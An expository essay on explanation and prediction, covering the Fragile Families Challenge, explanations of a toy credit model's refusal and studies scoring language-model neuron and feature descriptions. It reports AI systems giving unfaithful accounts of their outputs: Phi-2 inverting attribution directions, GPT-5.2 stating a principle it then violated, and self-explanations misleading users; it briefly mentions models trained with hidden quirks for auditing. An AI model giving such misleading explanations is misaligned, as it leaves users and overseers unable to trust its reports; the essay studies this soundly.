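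Salganik and colleagues see at least three ways to reconcile the 750 articles with the teams' poor predictions. Social scientists may understand children's lives much less well than they thought. Prediction may be a bad measure of understanding. Or social scientists' understanding may be correct but incomplete, because it lacks a theory of why lives are hard to predict. The Dutch simulation is a small piece of such a theory.

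The worked example shows that a low score need not mean poor understanding. The variance of y is 0.25 + 0.01 + 1 = 1.26, and the two causes account for 0.26 of it. Someone who knew both coefficients exactly would score 0.26 ÷ 1.26, or about 0.21, which is close to the best score for grades in the Challenge. Without x₂, the score would be 0.20. With a sample of 2,121 families, researchers could estimate the x₂ coefficient of 0.1 with a standard error of only about 0.02. They could then be confident that help from neighbours makes a difference, even though knowing about it barely improves their predictions.

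Many findings in sociology concern differences of this kind between group averages. Lundberg and colleagues point out that researchers can estimate such averages well even when the people within each group vary a great deal. The accuracy of predictions doesn't establish whether such a difference is causal.

Low scores do count against bolder explanations. A best score of 0.2 would be evidence against the claim that a child's circumstances before the age of nine largely determine her grades at fifteen. It would not be conclusive, because a real pattern may be too complicated to learn from 2,121 families, or may depend on things the survey measured badly. But a sociologist who makes that claim needs to say which of these problems explains the low score. Salganik and colleagues note that predictability can be a sign of a rigid society, so low predictability may be good for children who start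 out disadvantaged.

Explanations of single lives are harder to judge. Bella's struggles seem to be explained by her father's death, but Hempel would ask whether someone who had known of the death in time would have expected her to struggle. Interviews can't settle this, because the families already knew how things had turned out, and forty families are too few to show how often children lose a father and keep up their grades. Researchers could test it by holding the competition again and giving the teams a list of the main events in each child's life between ages nine and fifteen. If the predictions hardly improved, stories like Bella's would seem less likely to be explanations Hempel could accept.

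Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, had argued that people judging an explanation should treat predictive accuracy and interpretability as complements, not substitutes. In 2021 Jake Hofman, Duncan Watts and several co-authors turned this into a proposal for combining the two aims, *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*. As Watts's Computational Social Science Lab summarises it, they sort research by whether it focuses on explanation or prediction, and by whether it concerns a situation as it is or the effects of changing it. Applied to schoolchildren, the four kinds of research might ask:

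| | Things as they are | After a change |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on explanation | How do grades differ between children who have and haven't suffered an eviction? | How much does preventing an eviction raise a child's grades? |
| Focus on prediction | What grades will this child get? | What grades will this child get if the city starts helping with rent? |

Hofman and his co-authors call work on the last kind of question "integrative modelling" and say social scientists rarely do it. They recommend testing models in settings other than the one that produced the data, labelling each study by the kind of question it answers, and registering predictions in advance. They would also like researchers who study causes to compete on common tasks, as researchers did for prediction in the Challenge.

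This would be a fairer test of sociological explanations than the Challenge, because a causal explanation should help most when something changes. It would also be harder to run. The Challenge's organisers could check each prediction against a grade the child had already reported, but nobody can observe the grades Bella would have had if her father had lived. Researchers would have to predict how help with rent will affect grades in a particular city, publish the prediction before the policy starts, and wait for the results.

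## A refused loan: explaining one decision of a learned model

The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge did not have to explain their predictions to the families, but a lender that refuses someone a loan often has to give a reason, even if a learned model made the decision. An applicant who asks for that reason is asking why the model turned down her application, not whether she would have repaid the loan.

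Suppose that a model calculates

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt

with both amounts in tens of thousands of pounds, and approves a loan if the score is at least 5. Real models use more variables and rarely come with a readable formula, but with this one we can check every answer. Ruth has an income of £40,000 and debts of £20,000. Her score is 8 − 6 = 2, so the model refuses her.

The formula and her two figures entail the refusal. If we count the formula as a law of this model, they form a good DN explanation, and anyone who had them in advance could have predicted the result. But Ruth may still want to know why the model refused her when it approved her neighbours. Owen also earns £40,000 but owes only £10,000, which gives him a score of 5. Nadia owes £20,000, as Ruth does, but she earns £60,000 and scores 6. The answer is Ruth's debt if she is comparing herself with Owen, and her income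 if she is comparing herself with Nadia.

Both answers are true of the model. In van Fraassen's terms, the topic stays the same but the contrast class changes, as when John's mother and the members of his country club ask why he has paresis. Computer scientists have begun to formalise such questions. *Why this and not that?* (2025) defines several versions of "Why P, but not Q?" in logic. One of its examples is why two people with similar backgrounds received different credit risk levels.

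### What would have changed the decision

Ruth may care more about getting a loan than about her neighbours. A counterfactual explanation describes how her circumstances would have had to differ for the model to approve her. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed giving people such explanations and recommended looking for the "closest possible world" in which the decision is different.

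If Ruth changes only one figure, she can get the loan by reducing her debt to £10,000 (8 − 3 = 5) or raising her income to £55,000 (11 − 6 = 5). The change in debt is smaller in pounds. But if applicants' incomes typically differ by £30,000 and their debts by only £10,000, the rise in income is half a typical difference and the fall in debt is a whole one, so the change in income is smaller on that scale. If Ruth can change both figures, the smallest change that gets her the loan, measured as straight-line distance in pounds, is to earn about £4,620 more and owe about £6,920 less.

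So even for a model this simple, the closest possible world depends on how we measure closeness. The effect is much larger in real data. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) applied ten counterfactual algorithms to one applicant in an Australian credit dataset. The explanations varied so widely that one could include any feature by choosing the right algorithm. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), even very similar methods can give significantly different counterfactuals.

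*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) argues that several counterfactual explanations for one decision are not necessarily a problem. That seems right as long as Ruth sees them all. Either change alone would win her the loan, and she knows better than the lender which is easier for her.

### How much each figure counted

Feature attribution answers a different question. It starts from the difference between Ruth's score and some reference score, and divides that difference among her figures. Suppose that the average applicant earns £50,000 and owes £10,000, and so scores 7. Ruth's score is 5 points lower:

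income: 2 × (4 − 5) = −2

debt: −3 × (2 − 1) = −3

Ruth can't tell from these numbers what to do. Her income cost her 2 points, but she can't assume that an average income would restore them and get her the loan. With an income of £50,000 and her present debts, she would score 4, and the model would still refuse her.

The numbers also depend on the reference:

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Ruth's income | Ruth's debt |
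|---|---|---|---|
| Average (income 5, debt 1) | 7 | −2 | −3 |
| Owen (income 4, debt 1) | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| Nadia (income 6, debt 2) | 6 | −4 | 0 |
| Nobody (income 0, debt 0) | 0 | +8 | −6 |

The rows for Owen and Nadia match the answers to Ruth's questions about them. In the last row, her income counts strongly in her favour. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) makes the same point about neural networks, where a feature that matters against one reference can become irrelevant against another.

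The two best-known methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It replaces the reference applicant's figures with Ruth's one at a time, measures how much each replacement changes the score, and averages the changes over every possible order. Here the order makes no difference, and SHAP gives −2 and −3. LIME creates many slightly altered copies of Ruth's figures, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients would be about 2 for income and −3 for debt, for Owen and Nadia as well as for Ruth. They show how the score responds to small changes and do not compare Ruth with another applicant.

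Even with the same method and reference, the attribution depends on which output we explain. Suppose we apply SHAP to the decision instead of the score, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. The model approves the average applicant. If we give her Ruth's income, she scores 5 and the model still approves her. If we give her Ruth's debt instead, she scores 4 and the model refuses her, as it does if we give her both. SHAP therefore attributes the whole refusal to debt and nothing to income, although a higher income would have got Ruth the loan.

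### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One scientist recalled an explanation in which a bankruptcy contributed to a loan refusal and another in which it counted against refusal.

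Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on the same predictions. For each pair of methods, they measured how many of the most important features matched, and whether both methods gave those features the same rank and direction. The methods disagreed more about 1,000 German loan applicants, described by twenty features, than about criminal defendants described by seven. They disagreed even more about a model that sorted news stories by topic, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. When the researchers asked users how they dealt with such conflicts, 86 per cent of the answers showed that users either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

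Recent figures for lending are not much better. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a model on a public set of 32,581 loan applications and used SHAP and LIME to rank the features by overall importance. The methods' top-ten lists shared eight features, but their top-three lists shared only one. LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. Some of the disagreement may be due to sampling, because they applied SHAP to 100 applicants and LIME to only 50.

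Relative to the average applicant, income raises the risk that Ruth's model predicts for everyone who earns less than £50,000 and lowers it for everyone who earns more. We should therefore expect a split near one half even from a perfectly stable model. Pratama and Tseng also worried that income raised the predicted risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the others, which they compared to a coin flip, but this split isn't evidence that the attributions are unreliable.

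Two methods can disagree because they measure different things or because one of them is noisy, and it is often hard to tell which. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined how sorting applicants' ages into bands affected SHAP and LIME. Changes in SHAP's figure for age correlated with changes in the model's output, with coefficients between 0.42 and 0.76. For LIME the correlation was about 0.10, as one might expect if LIME measures slopes. But LIME's results for the same person varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's, and this noise could have hidden a real effect. The study's design could not separate these possibilities.

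Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because each method depends on choices that its users rarely see. Two of these choices are the reference and what it means to leave a feature out, and the second can matter a great deal. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things that researchers should report with an attribution.

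Suppose the lender's records include postcodes, which the model ignores. Half the applicants live in the north of the city and earn £40,000 each, and the other half live in the south and earn £60,000 each. Debts are unrelated to where people live. Ruth lives in the north. One version of SHAP leaves out her income by replacing it with other applicants' incomes, chosen at random. It gives −2 for income and 0 for postcode. Another version calculates the expected score given only the facts that are left in. Because her postcode is enough to determine her income, this version splits the 2 points equally between them, giving −1 to each.

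The second version measures something sensible, roughly how much an outsider could learn about Ruth's score from each fact about her. But if the lender writes to her that her postcode lowered her score by a point, she will think the model used her postcode, which it didn't. Sarpong and Commey are right that the two versions compute different quantities, but only the first measures what Ruth would naturally be asking about.

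Explanations also vary between models that make the same decision. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) applied the same explanation method, SHAP, to different models on 24 datasets. In 35.4 per cent of 93,510 comparisons, SHAP ranked the features quite differently for two models that made the same prediction about a case (a rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 means the same order). Tree-based models had more similar rankings to each other than to a linear model. For some defendants classed as high-risk by both kinds of model, the tree model relied most on prior convictions and the linear model on age.

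The study calls this an "explanation lottery". It can happen because the models only had to give the same yes-or-no answer, which they could do by different calculations. A second lender whose model looked only at debt might also refuse Ruth. "Because of your debt" would then fully explain that lender's decision but only partly explain the first lender's. Like Breiman's equally good sets of five variables, the finding is a problem mainly for people who hope that an explanation of a model will also explain the world.

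### Letting the questioner choose

If different methods answer different questions, one solution is to find out what the person wants to know before choosing a method. In *Explanation from Specification*, Naik and Turán (2020) make such a proposal, based on van Fraassen's theory. Usually the designer chooses the form of the explanation, such as a small decision tree. Naik and Turán suggest that the user instead specify the relevance relation, meaning the kind of reason she wants, and that the designer then build a program that finds reasons of that kind or show that this is impossible.

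They have in mind fields such as chemistry, forensics and medicine, where people already know roughly what would count as an explanation. A chemist who wants to know why a network classed a molecule as toxic might ask for a part of the molecule, and could describe the kind of part in a query language that chemists use. A court might ask for arguments for and against a conclusion. In lending, Ruth could ask for changes she could make, while a regulator could ask whether the model treats two districts differently.

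The proposal deals well with disagreement between methods, because it gives a reason for choosing one. It gives less protection against wrong answers. Naik and Turán use Giovanni Boniolo's version of van Fraassen's theory, in which an answer must be "valid and plausible" relative to the questioner's context. They remark that "no notion of truth is involved" in the relevance relation. They do want the finished program to approximate the model accurately near the case in question, but they ask this of the designer and don't include it in the conditions for being an answer.

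Müller, Toborek and colleagues, in *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, think this leaves out an important part of van Fraassen's view, in which explanations draw on a theory. They propose treating the black box as a natural phenomenon and building an empirically adequate theory of it before anyone asks a question. The theory must agree with every recorded output, predict new ones well, and be open to revision when a new case contradicts it.

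Their program, CoBoT, builds such theories out of boxes. For Ruth's lender, one box might cover incomes from £30,000 to £45,000 with debts from £18,000 to £30,000, and carry the label "refuse". When a new case falls into a box with the wrong label, the program breaks up only that box. It answers "Why this class and not that one?" by giving the box that contains the case and the nearest box with a different label. Müller and colleagues tested it on a network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes. After 1,671 cases CoBoT had 72 boxes, which matched the network's answer for 87 per cent of new cases. With other settings this rose to 98 per cent, and on each of two further tasks the best setting reached at least 97 per cent.

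These figures are not quite predictions in Douglas's sense, because CoBoT has to run the network on a new case before it can decide which boxes to consult. It makes that decision by using an attribution method to find the features that mattered, and the choice of features can reveal part of the answer. In the abalone data, for example, one pair of features was associated with a single class.

CoBoT uses attributions because many different sets of boxes could match the network's outputs, and Müller and colleagues wanted boxes that also reflect how it produces those outputs. But they call this fidelity a pragmatic virtue, like keeping the rules short, and say the best attribution method is the most practical one. When LIME found no supporting feature for 56 per cent of the cases in one dataset, they switched to another method.

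This fits van Fraassen's agnosticism about unobservable things, but anyone with access to the model can observe whether Ruth's debt affected the decision by changing the debt and running the model again. Empirical adequacy also requires more than matching every case observed so far. In the city where everyone in the north earns £40,000, a theory that used postcodes in place of incomes would match every applicant on record, but it would fail if someone entered a northern postcode with an income of £60,000.

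### An answer that satisfies but is false

Suppose the lender tells Ruth that the model refused her because she has moved house twice in three years. She did move twice, and she knows lenders care about this, so she accepts the answer. But the model has no information about house moves and would have given her the same score if she had never moved.

Van Fraassen's theory makes it hard to say what is wrong with this answer. She did move, and that is the kind of fact she asked for. Neither she nor the person who wrote to her knows the model's formula, so judged by what they know, her moves may well favour refusal over approval. Lloyd and Anderson's answer to Kitcher and Salmon, that accepted science limits what can be relevant, doesn't help, because frequent moves may well be scientifically relevant to whether people repay their loans, even though they aren't relevant to this model's decision.

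Pratama and Tseng found a real example of a convincing but false answer. They gave some of their attributions to Phi-2, a small language model that Microsoft released in 2023, and asked it to turn them into a short explanation for a loan officer. One applicant earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. According to the attributions, the size of the loan raised the risk far more than anything else, while the applicant's age, income and purpose all lowered it slightly. Phi-2 wrote a fluent paragraph in which age, income and purpose raised the risk, and it did not mention the size of the loan. Pratama and Tseng suspect that it relied on common ideas about risky borrowers instead.

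One case doesn't show how often this happens, and much stronger language models are now available. Whichever model is used, Pratama and Tseng recommend checking automatically that the text names only features the model was given, gets their directions right, and mentions the most important one. These checks would have caught the error. However, they compare the text with the attributions, not with the lender's model, so they would not catch a faithful summary of a misleading attribution, such as the one that linked the refusal to Ruth's postcode.

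To rule out false answers, we have to add a condition about the model itself. The simplest is Woodward's condition that a fact about Ruth explains the refusal only if changing that fact in the input, and nothing else, could have changed the output. Debt and income pass this test, but house moves fail it. The test is far easier to apply here than in most of science, because a lender can change any figure in Ruth's application and rerun the model as often as it likes.

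*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) gives exact definitions of two kinds of reason. A set of features is a "sufficient reason" for a decision if keeping them fixed guarantees that decision, whatever the values of the other features. It is a "contrastive reason" if changing those features can alter the decision. Ruth's income and her debt are each a contrastive reason for her refusal, but neither is sufficient alone, since Owen has the same income and Nadia has the same debt, and both were approved. Someone who earned only £20,000 would score at most 4 even without debts, so their income alone would be a sufficient reason for refusal. As *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* points out, formal methods can guarantee such claims, while the most popular methods often lack a rigorous guarantee.

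An answer can pass these tests and still mislead. Imagine that the lender takes 3 points off everyone in Owen's district. He would then score 2, and the model would refuse him. The lender could truthfully tell him that it would have approved him if he had no debts, without mentioning that it would also have approved him if he lived elsewhere. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* warns that a bank might hide discrimination in this way, and *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) treats the selective choice of counterfactuals as a problem in its own right. Van Fraassen's theory is useful here. If Owen can choose the contrast, he can ask why the model refused him but approved someone in another district with the same income and debts, and the only true answer is where he lives.

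Explaining the model also doesn't fully explain the decision. In Pratama and Tseng's data, a past default hardly affected the model's output once the loan's grade, a rating from A to G, was included as an input. But they note that the grade depends partly on past defaults. In the terms used for the barometer, the grade nearly screens off the default. "Your past default made almost no difference to the model" may be true, but an applicant with a bad grade would be wrong to conclude that the default didn't matter.

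### What the European court required

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what people can demand to know about such decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, her credit score was good. European data protection law entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court had found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it. The court responsible for enforcing that decision asked the Court of Justice what the firm had to do.

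The Court of Justice reasoned that the right to an explanation exists because people need one to effectively contest an automated decision, as the law allows them to do. The firm must therefore describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. This excludes the answer about house moves, even if the customer would find it satisfying.

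The Court of Justice of the European Union also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A perfect DN explanation of the refusal could therefore fail to meet the legal standard. The Court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. The commentary presents this as a requirement, which seems to go further than the press release.

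Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court replied that a company making this claim must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which will weigh both sides' interests and decide how much the customer may see. She may therefore have to rely on someone else to check that the explanation she receives accurately describes the model.

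## Descriptions of neurons in language models, scored by prediction

A lender can check an explanation of a refusal by changing one of the applicant's figures and running the model again. Researchers who study the inside of language models often check an explanation differently, by scoring the predictions that someone makes from it. Hempel's symmetry thesis required only that an explanation could have served as a prediction, but this check requires someone to actually make the prediction.

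A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, it calculates many thousands of numbers to predict the next token. Researchers call the unit that produces one such number a neuron, and the number its activation. A neuron multiplies results from earlier in the calculation by weights set during training, adds them up, and passes on a modified total. If a neuron's activation is high at "Monday" and "Friday" and near zero at most other words, it is natural to describe it as a neuron for days of the week.

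GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 of these neurons, far too many for people to examine one by one. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the work to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. For each neuron they went through three steps:

1. GPT-4 received excerpts of text with the neuron's activation at each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.
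2. GPT-4 received the description and some other excerpts without the activations, and predicted the activation at each token.
3. A program calculated how well the predicted activations matched the real ones.

The match is a correlation. If p stands for the predictions, a for the real activations, and a bar for an average, the score is

r = Σ(p − p̄)(a − ā) ÷ √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²)

Suppose that the description is "days of the week" and the excerpt is "See you Monday morning then". These activations are invented:

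| Word | Predicted | Actual | p − p̄ | a − ā | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 6 |
| you | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 6 |
| Monday | 10 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| morning | 0 | 5 | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| then | 0 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 2 |

The products add up to 50. The squares of the fourth column add up to 80 and those of the fifth to 48, so the score is 50 ÷ √(80 × 48), or about 0.81. A perfect match would score 1, and unrelated numbers would score about 0. The description scores well even though the neuron also responds to "morning", which is not a day of the week. Doubling all the predictions would not change the score, because a correlation depends on the pattern of the numbers, not their size.

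Few real descriptions did as well as this one. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but "the vast majority" of descriptions scored poorly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, reports an average score of 0.15, with lower scores in later layers.

### Texts chosen to challenge a description

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 descriptions drawn at random from the best-scoring ones, about 1,700 with a score of at least 0.8. For each, they had another model list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description, put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large collection of text for words the neuron responded to, and checked whether those fitted the description.

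The neurons responded to 64 per cent of the words that matched their descriptions, and only half of the words they responded to were matches. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active somewhere in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

The original test could easily miss such errors because it used only ten excerpts, five in which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The five strongest excerpts will all contain "2000", as the description implies. Only an excerpt with "2001" in it can expose the mistake. If one excerpt in a hundred contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

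1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049

so the test will miss the mistake about 95 times in 100.

Their test was harsher than the original in one respect, because it counted any activation above zero as a response, while a correlation depends mostly on strong activations. A description of what activates a neuron most strongly could therefore be roughly right and still score badly. But "Thursday" is an obvious case for a neuron that is supposed to respond to days of the week.

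### Changing the neuron

A description can also be right about what a neuron responds to but leave out what the neuron does. OpenAI's example is a neuron that responds to full stops. It might help the model start the next word with a capital letter or count sentences.

Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons do what their descriptions suggest by changing the neurons' activations. They illustrate the method with a model that completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. A researcher runs the model on "The year after 2000 is", records a neuron's activation, and puts that value into the run about 2023. If the neuron represents the year, the model should now answer 2001. They applied the method to single neurons and groups of neurons in GPT-2 XL, using tasks about numbers, verbs, times and places, such as naming a country's capital.

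Changing a single neuron did not change the answer as predicted in any task tested. Changing groups of neurons picked by the scores of the relevant descriptions had about the same effect as changing neurons picked at random, except for numbers. Even for numbers, the effect was far weaker than when neurons were picked without the descriptions, by measuring directly how closely each neuron's activation followed the relevant words.

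The third method used only correlations and still picked out neurons that mattered, so this result doesn't show that causes are better than correlations. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for about 80 per cent of the effect. The descriptions therefore failed partly because they were inaccurate to begin with, and partly because each described a single neuron, when hundreds of neurons seem to contribute together.

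The descriptions were also never meant to cover how a neuron affects the model's answers. On Woodward's account, the neuron's activation and the model's answer need separate explanations. If replacing "Monday" with "table" stops the neuron from activating, then the word helps to explain the activation. Testing whether the activation helps to explain the model's answer requires changing the activation itself.

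### From neurons to features

Single neurons are often a poor choice because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe the usual remedy, the sparse autoencoder. This is a small extra network that learns to rewrite all the activations of a layer as a sum of a few patterns from a large stock:

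activations ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern across the whole layer, and each f is the strength of that pattern at the current token. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any one token. Researchers call the patterns features and hope that each stands for a single concept.

A large model can have millions of features, and predicting a number for every token is slow. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore introduced tests that take less compute. In detection, a model reads a description and some excerpts, and answers yes or no to whether the feature is active in each. In fuzzing, some words in the excerpts are marked, and the model answers whether they are the ones the description picks out. The paper also proposed scoring a description by what happens when someone changes the feature, and found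 that this could explain some features that the other tests missed.

Scores in recent work are much higher than 0.15 but aren't comparable with it, because random guessing would get 50 per cent on the newer test and about 0 on the correlation. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model built so that few of its neurons are active at once. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions for 100 of these neurons and used each description to sort 20 new excerpts, half of which activated the neuron. It was right 86.6 per cent of the time, 43 per cent better than for an ordinary model of similar quality, which implies about 61 per cent for the ordinary one.

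Sorting active excerpts from silent ones can also be too easy, since a random silent excerpt usually has nothing to do with the description. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) added silent excerpts in which a similar feature was active, so that "days of the week" might be tested against excerpts about months. It also had two models test each other's descriptions, so that neither scored its own. Human ratings have a related problem, because studies usually show raters only the inputs that activate a neuron most, as *Beyond Top Activations* points out.

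Zhang and Wang raise another problem with rare features. They imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active at only one token in 10,000. A random sample of text may well contain neither, so a description that mentions only Socrates would pass. They also evaluated hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found that the features that contribute most to a model's activations tend to have the worst descriptions. An average that weights all features equally therefore overstates how much of the model people can describe.

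### High scores without a description

A score means little unless we know what score someone could get without the description. In the earlier example, "See you Monday morning then", a rule that always predicts 10 for the middle word and 0 for the others would also score 0.81, regardless of the description.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the rule of always choosing the middle token works on real data. The public website Neuronpedia stores 17-token excerpts, cut so that the strongest activation usually falls on the middle token. Across 500 features of a small version of GPT-2, the rule gives an average correlation of 0.73.

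The fuzzing tests on the same site contain a different clue, the number of marked words. The program that prepares the tests marks an average of 3.6 words in the silent excerpts and 1.9 in the active ones, and within each test all the silent excerpts have the same number of marks. A rule that gives "no" for every excerpt with that number and "yes" for the rest is right 96.9 per cent of the time, averaged over active and silent excerpts. The language models that were given the descriptions were right 83.8 per cent of the time.

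The language models may not have used the counting rule. When Chen evened out the marks, the rule's score fell to 50 per cent, while the language model he retested scored as well as before. He concludes that we can learn little about the descriptions from the level of these scores, but he does not claim that published rankings of features are wrong.

Chen also cut new excerpts at random places and had a commercial model called Jev predict the activations. The average correlation for 49 features was 0.33 with the right descriptions and 0.01 with descriptions shuffled between features. The descriptions therefore contain information about when a feature is active, though a correlation of 0.33 leaves most of the variation unpredicted.

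More worryingly, two other studies that Chen cites found that sparse autoencoders score almost as well on a transformer with random weights as on a trained one. A random network has learned nothing, so a good description of one of its features can't be describing anything it learned. The description may score well simply because each word enters the network as its own set of numbers, and some feature will respond to that set whether or not the network has learned to use it.

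Researchers who study word embeddings have run into the same problem. An embedding is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a word, and words that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings. Psychologists have collected properties that people associate with words, such as that a raven is a bird. Many studies train a program to predict these properties from the embeddings and, when it succeeds, conclude that the embeddings contain knowledge of them.

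Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction is not Explanation*, tested this reasoning using BERT, a 2018 language model, and three lists of properties. They compared the real properties with randomly shuffled ones and with a nonsense quantity, the difference in number of letters between the word and the property's name. They also predicted each list from itself to see how well the method could do at best.

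| List | Real properties | Shuffled | Letter difference | Real list predicted from itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

The scores for McRae and Buchanan combine how many of the predicted properties are correct with how many of the correct ones the program predicts. The score for Binder, in which people rated every word on every property, is a correlation between rankings. The Binder score is misleadingly high, because the nonsense did almost as well as the ratings on that list. The scores for the other two lists are low, but they are close to the best the method can do.

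In another test, Herasimchyk and colleagues gave every word in the McRae list the wrong categories, so that a raven might be a fruit and a building. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. The small drop is less surprising given that the average word has 13 properties, only a few of which are categories. Still, it means that a score can be good even when the most basic facts about a word are wrong.

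They argue that the method recovers which words resemble each other but not the properties that make them alike. When they measured how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours in the Binder list the program recovered, the real ratings scored 0.56 and the nonsense ratings 0.30. An embedding that puts ravens near crows doesn't show whether the model has grouped them as birds, black things or words that appear in the same stories. Still, the real properties did better than the shuffled ones on all three lists, so the embeddings contain something relevant to those properties.

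### Predicting what the model will answer

Most people who want an explanation of a language model care more about its answers than its neurons. Researchers can also score explanations of answers by prediction. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. In forward simulation, someone sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and predict what the model will do when the input changes.

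Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave the second test to 28 people. The participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, and predicted its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some participants switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a plausible detail in the explanation that had no bearing on GPT-4's answer to the related question.

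Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, got better results by using language models to make the predictions. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, then changed one or two facts about the patient. Five other models predicted the new answers with and without the first model's explanation. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation brought about:

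gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30 per cent. Across the 18 models the gain was between 11 and 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid intervening. That principle clearly implied that it would also let the car drive on if the men and women changed places, but in that case it swerved into the men.

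Descriptions of features have done less well on this kind of test. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected thousands of odd behaviours in language models and found their causes by experiment. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change the behaviour. Some of the time, Claude could look up which features were active at chosen words, with an automatically generated description of each.

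The descriptions did not improve its predictions, and neither did two other tools for reading a model's activations. One of those tools produces free-text descriptions of activations, and its descriptions included an explicit causal claim for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that mattered. They usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but the reader had to guess that the two were connected. Similarly, a list of active features may include both "names of limits" and "ranges of numbers" without showing that the first caused the mistake about the second.

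The result has limits. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor change the activations, because doing so could have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The same kinds of tools have also helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk and asked others to find it.

### Is prediction the right measure?

Researchers score descriptions this way partly because it costs less. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI put the cost of describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 at $1,300 or $8,500, depending on the model used, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Another advantage is that anyone can check the results. OpenAI published its descriptions and scores for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, and Neuronpedia stores the individual answers behind its scores. Both Chen and Huang et al. could find the faults in these tests only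 because the data were public.

The best argument for predictive scoring is that it exposes explanations that only sound good. Descriptions written by people also scored poorly on the GPT-2 neurons. Without the scores, readers would probably have accepted many of them as discoveries.

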